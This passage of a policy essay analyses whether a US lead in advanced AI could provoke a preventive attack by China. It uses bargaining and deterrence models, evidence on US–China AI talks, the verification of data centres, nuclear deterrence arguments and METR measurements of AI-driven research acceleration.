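As far as public reports show, neither government has offered the other a verifiable limit on how capable its AI may become, so the evidence about China is indirect.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all, partly because they see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China being in such a race was created and spread almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States. RAND mentions evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China would lose relatively little from a limit on those models. However, Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

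Even if China is not racing, it might still refuse inspections. It may lack the chips to race, or it may intend to start later.

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Communist Party's newspaper then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026). In July, Xi called for a global effort to govern AI but objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). He was complaining about American restrictions on sharing technology, which suggests that China might want better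 access to chips in return for accepting limits.

The talks have produced modest results. In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit in Washington that month they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though there were no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

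Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge covers how states use AI, not how capable it becomes, so a state could honour it in full and still build superintelligence.

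There is also evidence against Chinese restraint. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If the accusation is true, China is trying hard to catch up, though a country that felt threatened might do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade board the two countries set up appears to leave out the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and Taiwan.

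This seems to be fairly good evidence that China would discuss limits and weak evidence that it would let foreigners inspect its data centres. Friendly statements are easy to make, particularly for the country that is behind. But they give no reason to assume that China would refuse, and it is the American president who has publicly rejected international rules.

### How a refusal looks to the rival

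A leader that turns down restraint gives the rival new information about its aims. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how states that only want safety can get into a spiral of hostility, in which each arms itself out of fear and interprets the other's arms as a sign of aggression. RAND, citing Jervis, notes that this is especially likely when offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart, which seems true of general-purpose AI. Jervis also saw a psychological cause, which is that a government that knows its intentions are peaceful tends to assume everyone else can see this, so it concludes that anyone who resists it must be hostile.

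Andrew Kydd later used game theory to study the same problem. He defines trusting another state as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Refusing restraint damages this trust if states that would exploit cooperation are more likely to refuse than states that would return it.

Suppose the rival initially sees a 30 percent chance that the leader is expansionist and a 70 percent chance that it is merely mistrustful. Expansionist leaders would refuse restraint 90 percent of the time, and mistrustful ones 40 percent. Out of 100 such leaders, 27 expansionist ones and 28 mistrustful ones would refuse. After a refusal, the rival should raise its estimate from 30 percent to about 49 percent (27 out of 55). Had the leader accepted, the estimate would have fallen to about 7 percent (3 out of 45).

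In the earlier model, a change of this size can be enough to cause a war. If war brings the rival a loss of 10 and an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 in total, attacking now is worth −5 to it. If it waits, it gets at most today's prize, worth 1, and nothing later. An expansionist leader would also subjugate the rival next period, a loss of 15, or 13.5 discounted to today.

| | Chance the leader is expansionist | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Rival's choice |
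|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has not refused restraint | 30% | −3.05 | −5 | wait |
| Leader has refused restraint | 49% | −5.63 | −5 | attack |

The rival attacks once it puts the chance above about 44 percent. In this example, a lead provokes an attack if the leader refused restraint to get it, but not if the same lead came about without any refusal, perhaps because companies built it while their government paid little attention.

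The result depends on how often the rival thinks a mistrustful leader would refuse. Above about 48 percent, a refusal no longer makes an attack worthwhile. A rival that understands why others fear it might put the figure at 80 percent, and a refusal would then raise its estimate only to about 33 percent. A rival that cannot imagine why anyone would distrust it might put the figure at 10 percent, and its estimate would jump to 79 percent. The mistake Jervis described could do the most damage here. Evidence of Chinese theft or cheating therefore gives an American refusal a more innocent explanation, if Beijing knows that Washington has it.

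The example also assumes that a mistrustful leader would spare the rival but take the whole prize. If the rival could count on such a leader to leave it about 14 percent of the prize in each later period, it would wait even after the refusal. And if losing a war today would also mean subjugation, the rival would have no reason to attack even a leader it knew to be expansionist.

The reasons a leader gives for refusing probably matter too. Trump's stated objection to global rules is that they would slow innovation, and he was not turning down a specific, checkable offer from China. Beijing should learn less from his refusal than from one that came with talk of dominance. But it has also heard talk of dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,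 wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The rival will most likely respond to a refusal by speeding up its own programme. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. Speeding up could make a preventive attack less likely, because a rival that thinks it might win has less reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman accept this but point out that the race would have to be dangerously close, with almost all effort going into speed and neither side far enough ahead to slow down for safety.

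### Whether a security-seeking rival would attack

There is some tension in the argument, because the rivals with a good claim that the leader should have held back may be the least likely to attack. The argument applies only to a rival that would have accepted restraint, which usually means one that seeks security. A state that mainly wants to be safe may be especially reluctant to start a war. An expansionist rival might be readier to fight, but a lead over it is less likely to be unneeded.

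In the example, a more cautious rival might count the cost of war as 12 instead of 10. It would then attack only if it put the chance that the leader was expansionist above about 59 percent, so the refusal would not be enough to make it attack. But such a rival may also fear subjugation more. If it counted subjugation as a loss of 20 instead of 15, the threshold would fall back to its original 44 percent. Caution about war raises the threshold and fear of subjugation lowers it, and we can't tell which effect is stronger just from a state's general interest in security.

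Katzke and Futerman expect fear of the leader to outweigh the risks of attacking in at least some cases. They think a state that cares above all about survival might attack a project that threatened to remove its nuclear deterrent. They suggest it might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. That hope matters because no fear of the leader could justify starting a full nuclear exchange.

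## When the power shift is chosen and partly hidden

The numerical example raises a serious objection to the whole argument. In it, a leader that foresaw the attack would have done better not to race. If real leaders can work this out too, they will hold back, and their rivals will have no reason for a preventive attack.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds a theory of war around this point. Scholars often blame preventive wars on economic growth, which changes the balance of power without any government choosing it (an exogenous shift). Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, fast shifts come from military investments that states choose to make (an endogenous shift). *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher's short account of their article, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies were growing quickly relative to the American one, but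 neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never considered them a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would have made it safe from American invasion for the first time.

### Why a visible race should not lead to war

Military investments take time to pay off. A state may need many years to build a nuclear weapon, and an opponent that sees the programme can attack before it succeeds. If the attack would work and the opponent would rather attack than live with a nuclear-armed neighbour, the state has no reason to start. If the opponent would rather not attack, the state builds its weapons and power shifts peacefully. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent. The state still can't make a believable promise about the future, but the threat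 of attack deters it from seeking more power.

Kocher, writing when the article came out, found this somewhat reassuring about the United States and China. China had acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, so it could not shock anyone by doing so now. A navy able to project power around the world would take decades to build, and the United States would see it coming. Kocher was treating the United States as the declining state, but in the argument about AI it is usually the rising one, and the shift might take a couple of years.

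This change of roles may weaken the threat. When the United States threatens Iran, it is trying to stop a much weaker state from catching up. A rival that is behind in AI would be threatening a state at least as strong as itself, and the leader might reasonably doubt that the rival would follow through. If the leader is right, it races and nobody attacks. But if it has misjudged the rival's willingness to fight, the private information problem again leads to war.

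### The temptation to race in secret

Suppose the leader gains 4 if it races unnoticed, loses 10 if the rival catches it and attacks, and gets nothing if it holds back. If d is the chance of detection, racing is worth

4(1 − d) − 10d

This is positive when d is below 4/14, or about 29 percent. The rival can therefore deter this leader even if its surveillance misses most secret races.

A leader that expects more from winning is harder to deter. If it would gain 40 instead of 4, it would race whenever the chance of detection was below 80 percent. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage therefore gives the leader more reason to gamble and the rival more reason to attack.

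Deterrence also depends on how likely the attack is to work. Suppose it fails half the time, and a leader that survives a failed attack still gains 2. A leader that is caught now loses 4 on average, so it races if the chance of detection is below 50 percent. If the attack had less than a one in six chance of working, the leader would race even if detection were certain. Sabotage that carries little downside for the rival but is unreliable could then lead to a conflict that both sides expected, which is an exception to the rule that transparency brings peace.

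### Attacking a leader that is not racing

The rival knows that the leader is tempted to race in secret and present it with a finished system. Debs and Monteiro show that a state in this position may attack without conclusive evidence, and so may attack a state that was not arming. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme. The political scientist David Lake objected that the Bush administration was not uncertain, because everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. He may be right about what the administration believed, but it could hold that mistaken belief so confidently only because it could not see what Iraq was doing.

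Suppose an AI rival first thinks it 40 percent likely that the leader is close to a breakthrough. It then sees a warning sign, such as a sudden stop in publications by the leader's researchers. The sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a breakthrough is close and in 30 percent of cases where it isn't. In 100 such cases, the rival would see the following:

| | Sign appears | No sign |
|---|---|---|
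| Breakthrough is close | 32 | 8 |
| No breakthrough is close | 18 | 42 |

After the sign, a breakthrough is 64 percent likely (32 out of 50). If the rival attacks whenever it sees the sign, 36 percent of its attacks will be mistaken, and it will still miss a fifth of the real breakthroughs.

The rival might attack anyway. If it would lose 10 by attacking and 20 from a breakthrough that the attack would reliably prevent, attacking is worthwhile whenever it thinks a breakthrough is more than 50 percent likely. If it would lose 70 from the breakthrough, it should attack even when it sees no sign of one, because a breakthrough is still 16 percent likely and the threshold has fallen to about 14 percent.

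The initial 40 percent should not be fixed, because the leader decides whether to race partly by guessing how the rival will respond. Suppose the sign appears 80 percent of the time if the leader races and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't, and that any attack lowers the leader's payoff by 10. A leader that expects an attack after every sign will hold back. But a rival that is sure the leader is holding back should ignore the sign, and then the leader can safely race.

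Neither side can therefore settle on a predictable policy. With the payoffs above (4 for a successful race and 20 for the rival's loss), in the stable outcome the leader races about 27 percent of the time and the rival attacks after about 49 percent of signs. The rival attacks in about 21 percent of all cases, and half of its attacks hit a leader that was holding back. This happens even though both sides reason correctly. A leader that is holding back would avoid these attacks if it could prove its restraint, so it has a strong reason to let the rival inspect its work.

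Some kinds of uncertainty make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in this model, but less often than in standard models. Its states are uncertain about how far power will shift, while Debs and Monteiro focus on uncertainty about whether a state is secretly investing. An AI rival would face both kinds, and it is hard to say which would matter more.

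### Bargaining over growth itself

A leader that wants to grow can do so more slowly, without racing flat out or stopping. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not offer to rise less. In the paper's model, two states bargain over a territory in two periods. Each offer covers both the territory and the capabilities, such as weapons and troops, that determine who would win a war in the next period. A rising state that gives up enough of these capabilities now will be too weak to make large demands later, so its opponent doesn't have to trust its promises.

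Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. In the earlier example, the leader used the same method when it avoided war by limiting its own gains.

States have sometimes chosen to limit their own military power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 eased tensions among the United States, Britain and Japan by limiting their fleets, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects its growth to cause trouble may quietly decide not to grow, without a treaty to record the decision.

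The model assumes that states can adjust their power as finely as they need to. Chadefaux points out that some capabilities arrive all at once, as with a country's first nuclear weapon. If AI capability jumped in the same way, the leader might be unable to stop at a level that was both useful to itself and tolerable to the rival.

Another difficulty is that a leader can't give up what its researchers have learned. Chadefaux replies that knowledge mostly adds to the value of material resources, so a state can offset it by giving up some of those resources. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms mattered equally, a leader whose algorithms became four times as efficient could cancel the gain by using a quarter of the chips. But the rival would have to know about the better algorithms to know how many chips to ask the leader to give up.

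AI also makes countries richer, so a country that limits it gives up more than one that scraps battleships. In a second version of the model, the same asset provides both wealth and power, and war can occur if the two states value the future differently. A rising state that cares mainly about the present won't give up enough now to satisfy a declining state that cares about the future. Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. Most writers on AI picture the United States and China in roughly this way, though Chadefaux warns that a government's patience is hard to measure.

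Other countries and domestic politics can also make concessions difficult. A leading country that weakens itself to reassure one rival becomes weaker against everyone else. Its citizens may see the concession as a betrayal. Some Japanese nationalists saw the London naval agreement that way when Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government signed it in 1930, and an assassin tried to kill Hamaguchi that year.

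### What a rival can see of AI progress

The deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe and the bargaining that Chadefaux describes both work best when the rival can see how the leader's power is changing. Some AI investment is easy to see. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, large data centres need cooling equipment that is hard to hide, and researchers can estimate a site's capacity fairly precisely from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

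A data centre is close to the kind of investment that a threat of attack should be able to deter, because it takes time to build and is useless until it is running. American companies are building them openly, and as far as public reports show, China has not threatened to attack them. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, China either doesn't expect a dangerous shift in power or doesn't think an attack would be worth the consequences.

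Smaller sites are harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI warning that its searches may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals use power in much the same way.

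A determined leader might also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data centre equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is technically feasible and might go completely unnoticed once running. Satellites would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. A developer could also spread training across many small sites, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a very scattered network would probably need many accomplices.

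It is harder to tell what goes on inside a data centre. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signs alone can show whether a site's computing is civilian or military. A site used to answer customers' questions one month could be used for automated AI research the next and look the same from above. Companies have also sometimes withheld finished models for many months, so a rival that judged them by their released products would be relying on out-of-date information.

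These hidden improvements may also take effect quickly. A better algorithm can make the leader's existing chips more useful without any new construction for the rival to notice. The rival may therefore get the least warning of the changes it would have to respond to most quickly.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state that watched mainly chips and data centres might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and think it was racing to superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American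 competitors.

Better spying would reduce these mistakes, but AI Frontiers notes that a spy who can monitor a programme may also be able to steal from it. A leader that isn't racing may therefore still want to keep its rival out, so secrecy is weak evidence that a leader is racing.

### When companies do the choosing

The threat of attack deters racing only if whoever decides to race would suffer from the attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that in the United States many private companies make the key decisions about AI. Suppose that, in the first example, a company would receive the whole gain of 4 but bear only a tenth of the loss. It would race at any chance of detection below 80 percent, while a government that bore the full loss would race only if the chance were below 29 percent.

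The government could restrain the company, but only if it knew what the company was doing and took the threat seriously. IAPS expects Washington to become more involved if China starts sabotaging American projects, so deterrence might begin to work only after the first attacks. A clear private warning from Beijing might have the same effect earlier, if Washington believed it.

A rival would also have to follow many companies. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models (the most capable ones), and the rival might mistake one company's gamble for national policy.

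### Would a faster race be safer?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that if uncertainty causes mistaken attacks, a long race might be more dangerous than a short one. She sees the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure about each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks governments would have more stable expectations if progress were quick and they could follow it through published test results and estimates of computing power. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions.

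Brundage, whose chapter is not a direct reply, thinks the pace of competition is itself the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners on safety, and Brundage notes that external testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after governments had spent a long time developing ideas about deterrence, setting up ways to communicate and agreeing on how to build confidence. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, and a frightened state might feel it had to strike first on incomplete information.

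The disagreement depends on how much a faster race raises the yearly risk of a mistaken attack. If each year of uncertainty carries a 5 percent risk, the total risk is about 64 percent over 20 years and 14 percent over three. The short race is safer unless hurrying raises the yearly risk nearly sixfold, to about 29 percent. The yearly risk could rise considerably if governments had less time to check their evidence. In the earlier example, if the rival waited for a second, independent and equally reliable sign, the share of its attacks that were mistaken would fall from 36 to about 17 percent, but in a fast race it might not be able to wait.

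Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has been much closer to what Brundage expected. The long wait that worried Kreps now seems less likely, so there is less to gain from speeding up.

Kreps's case seems stronger for transparency than for speed, and Brundage also wants governments to be able to check what others are doing. But governments may not get both speed and transparency. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its opponent stays secretive could be at a disadvantage, and the editors of the collection ask whether competition makes openness less likely. Openness also wouldn't calm every rival. If only the leader is advancing quickly, letting a rival see its progress clearly removes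 the risk of a false alarm but also confirms that the danger is real. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, the rival would then threaten to attack, and peace would depend on the leader believing the threat early enough to stop advancing.

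## Whether an AI lead shifts power enough

A rival that can watch the leader's progress still has to judge how much power that progress will bring. In the worked example, the leader could compensate the rival if the rival's chance of winning a war fell by up to just under 8 percentage points a year. A faster fall gave the rival a reason to attack. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so even a long AI lead might not shift power that far.

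### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives

Fearon makes this argument at length in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and he applies it to everything from today's models to superintelligence. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that, until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy the cities without winning a battle, so its survival depends much less on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't managed to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

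Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and a weaker side can win if it cares more. AI could make the leader far stronger on the battlefield without making it more willing to lose cities. A rival defending its own existence could therefore still hold out, but it would be less secure in a dispute over territory that matters less to it.

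To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, such as finding and sinking several submarines simultaneously. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the strike would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of success would require each step to work about 99.995 percent of the time. Real plans include backups, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty. But nobody can rehearse the whole operation, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success.

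The attacker needs to be very confident because retaliation would be so costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Write π for the chance that the strike succeeds, D for the damage from retaliation if it fails and I for the cost of mounting it. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose success is worth 10, the whole value of the prize in the earlier example, and retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000. Even if the strike involved no other losses, it would need a better than 99 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. At 95 percent, the attacker's average gain would be 9.5 and its average loss 50. The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, likewise think a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes.

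The same paper concludes that deterrence fails in a race to AGI, but it gets this result by assuming that the first state to build AGI will dominate all others completely, with no credible threat of retaliation. Fearon disputes this assumption.

He also expects the rival to respond. It could build decoys, more thoroughly disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict it before the order goes out. The rival could also stop relying on missiles, for example by smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's territory or hiding them in the sea. Many of these options don't require AGI.

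Fearon concludes that neither an intense arms race nor a preemptive attack is warranted. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological weapons and help propagandists destroy trust within societies. He allows that one capability, highly effective mind control, would defeat his argument, but he finds it fanciful.

### Growth, cyberattacks and new weapons

Economic growth could produce the largest shift in resources, though probably not the fastest. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it up. If two economies start out equal, and the leader's then grows by 30 percent a year while the rival's grows by 5 percent, the leader's will be about 1.5 times the size of the rival's after two years and 8.5 times after ten. Such a shift would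 have been frightening before 1945. If Fearon is right, it would give the leader little power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, though the leader could still use the wealth to pay for other routes to an advantage.

Cyberattacks could work much sooner because they need no new factories. Fearon accepts that AGI might disable an opponent's nuclear command systems, but he expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly by bombing the opponent or overthrowing its government. If both sides had penetrated each other's networks, neither could be sure that its own forces would work, which might make both more cautious. But if the leader could do this while keeping its own networks secure, Fearon thinks its conventional forces might gain a large short-term advantage. That could matter in a war over Taiwan even if it didn't threaten China's survival.

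New conventional weapons would take longer because they require factories and training. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, since an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory. He points to Ukraine's use of drones to slow the Russian advance. But drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so the side that adopts a new weapon first can sometimes take territory with it. Others can usually copy or counter the weapon, so the advantage probably wouldn't last without a continuing lead.

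### Missile defence and threats to retaliation

The most detailed recent case against Fearon's view is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle but prohibitively expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once:

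- Radar satellites could look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and underwater drones could follow the submarines once found.
- The same satellites could track missile launchers mounted on trucks.
- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived the first strike.
- More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands and making an attack easier for a government to contemplate.

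In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale finds that such a strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers at known bases, so the attacker's hardest task would be finding the few submarines at sea. Pimpale estimates that a country could gain this capability two to five years after achieving a sufficient AI lead.

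The cost argument seems weaker than it first looks. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The forecast is for only a tenfold cut, which would make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even that would be hard to achieve. At the two space launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, between 31 and 51 percent of spending goes on producing and delivering what they sell. If AI made all their research, administration and sales free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects AI to cut production costs too, because many components cost far more than the materials in them. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

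Cheaper interceptors would help a lot against missiles without decoys, but decoys could undo much of the gain. According to Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. The results below are for a rival left with 25 single-warhead missiles after a first strike. They assume that interceptors miss independently of each other and that the United States spreads them as evenly as it can. When there are no decoys, they also assume it fires at least two interceptors at any missile it engages.

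| American interceptors | Decoys per missile | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 7 to 8 |
| 440 | 0 | almost none |
| 440 | 10, which interceptors can't tell from warheads | 7 to 8 |

Pimpale replies that a leader with better AI could keep inventing answers to the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. This may be true of designs, but the rival could also send its submarines to sea and its launchers out onto the roads, which is one of its best responses and requires no invention. It could do this as soon as it became suspicious, and a project involving tens of thousands of interceptors would give it plenty of reason to be. Pimpale agrees that dispersing these forces would make a strike much harder.

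Lower cost also doesn't solve Fearon's problem that nobody could test the attack, so a cautious leader would probably never launch it. But the rival can't be sure that the leader will be cautious, and it might fear nuclear blackmail more than a strike. Pimpale's work makes it reasonable for a government to worry about losing its deterrent in the 2030s, but doesn't show that this would happen.

### How likely is a decisive advantage?

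*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone built superintelligence. Delaney writes that the country could outgrow the rest of the world, invent and deploy "wonder weapons", or undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The essay doesn't explain how it gets from these possibilities to its estimate.

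One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 percent. They thought that most of the weapons people imagine would not reliably prevent retaliation, that becoming much better than the best human hackers would be very hard, and that there are potential defences against drone swarms. Another reader expected even superintelligence to look mostly like an ordinary commercial product. They thought its military uses would spread gradually, as those of computers did, and other governments might never see a moment that called for an attack.

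Patell and Guest report that Coates, in forthcoming work, also considers a decisive advantage unlikely. They point out that a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They also note that a rival might expect even a real advantage to be temporary because it could catch up later.

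In one version of the worked example, the rival attacked only if it saw more than a one in three chance of being destroyed later. If the leader has a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, the risk to the rival stays below that threshold. If the chance is 50 percent, the rival attacks only if it also thinks there is more than a two in three chance that the leader would use the advantage to destroy it. Delaney's 50 percent figure applies only if one country alone reaches superintelligence. If the chance of that were one in five, the overall chance of a decisive advantage by this route would be about 10 percent.

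In a later article for IAPS, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney concedes, however, that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. An attempt to disable every Chinese missile with tiny drones, for instance, might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Delaney also says that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a threshold first. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China probably wouldn't lose its power, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

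The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about nuclear weapons. A combination of smaller advantages, such as rapid growth, better cyberattacks and a weakening of the rival's deterrent, is harder to dismiss. Together they might give the leader a lot of influence without letting it conquer anyone. The rival would then have something to lose, but its survival would not be at stake, so it would have less reason to risk a nuclear war.

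### How fast the gap could grow, and how long it could last

AI itself is improving very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measured this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by how long people need to do the tasks that models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the November 2026 update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Pimpale starts from AI that can do one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time in 2026 and expects it to handle tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. If the length doubled every four months, AI would go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in 20 months, so the software side of Pimpale's scenario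 may arrive early.

AI progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The same researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A first strike can never be rehearsed, so planning one would presumably depend heavily on judgements that are also hard to check.

AI is also speeding up AI research, which could widen a lead. METR studied the American developer Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.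 Outsiders can't easily check the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The table shows how that lead would grow if American developers sped up by the amounts METR considered and Chinese developers didn't speed up. In the table, the lead is the time China would need, at its present pace, to reach the level the United States had already reached.

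| American pace compared with Chinese | Lead after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9 months |
| 1.4 times | 17 months |
| 2 times | 31 months |
| 2.9 times | 53 months |

A lead as long as the larger figures would allow enough time for at least the quicker of Pimpale's military projects. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their research. If they accelerated as much as American developers, the lead wouldn't grow.

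China could also steal the leader's models. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the United States get to AGI first, learn its secrets and use the technology more effectively. An attack would spoil this plan. A stolen model would be less useful to China if it lacked the chips to run many copies, as IAPS points out, so American chip controls may make the lead both longer-lasting and more threatening.

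An AI lead also shifts power more slowly because armed forces take time to adopt new technology. Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into their economies and militaries. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, makes the same point about military doctrine and testing, though it accepts that very rapid progress in AI could open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals adapt. With a seven-month gap, China would match today's American AI well before the United States could finish an arsenal designed with it. A lasting military advantage therefore requires the AI lead to keep growing, or at least to persist for years.

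On present evidence, a sudden collapse in China's ability to protect itself seems unlikely. Its chance of winning a conventional war over something like Taiwan might fall by more than 8 percentage points a year, particularly because of cyberattacks. But a nuclear-armed state could respond to that in many ways short of a preventive attack.

### When leaders believe the shift is coming

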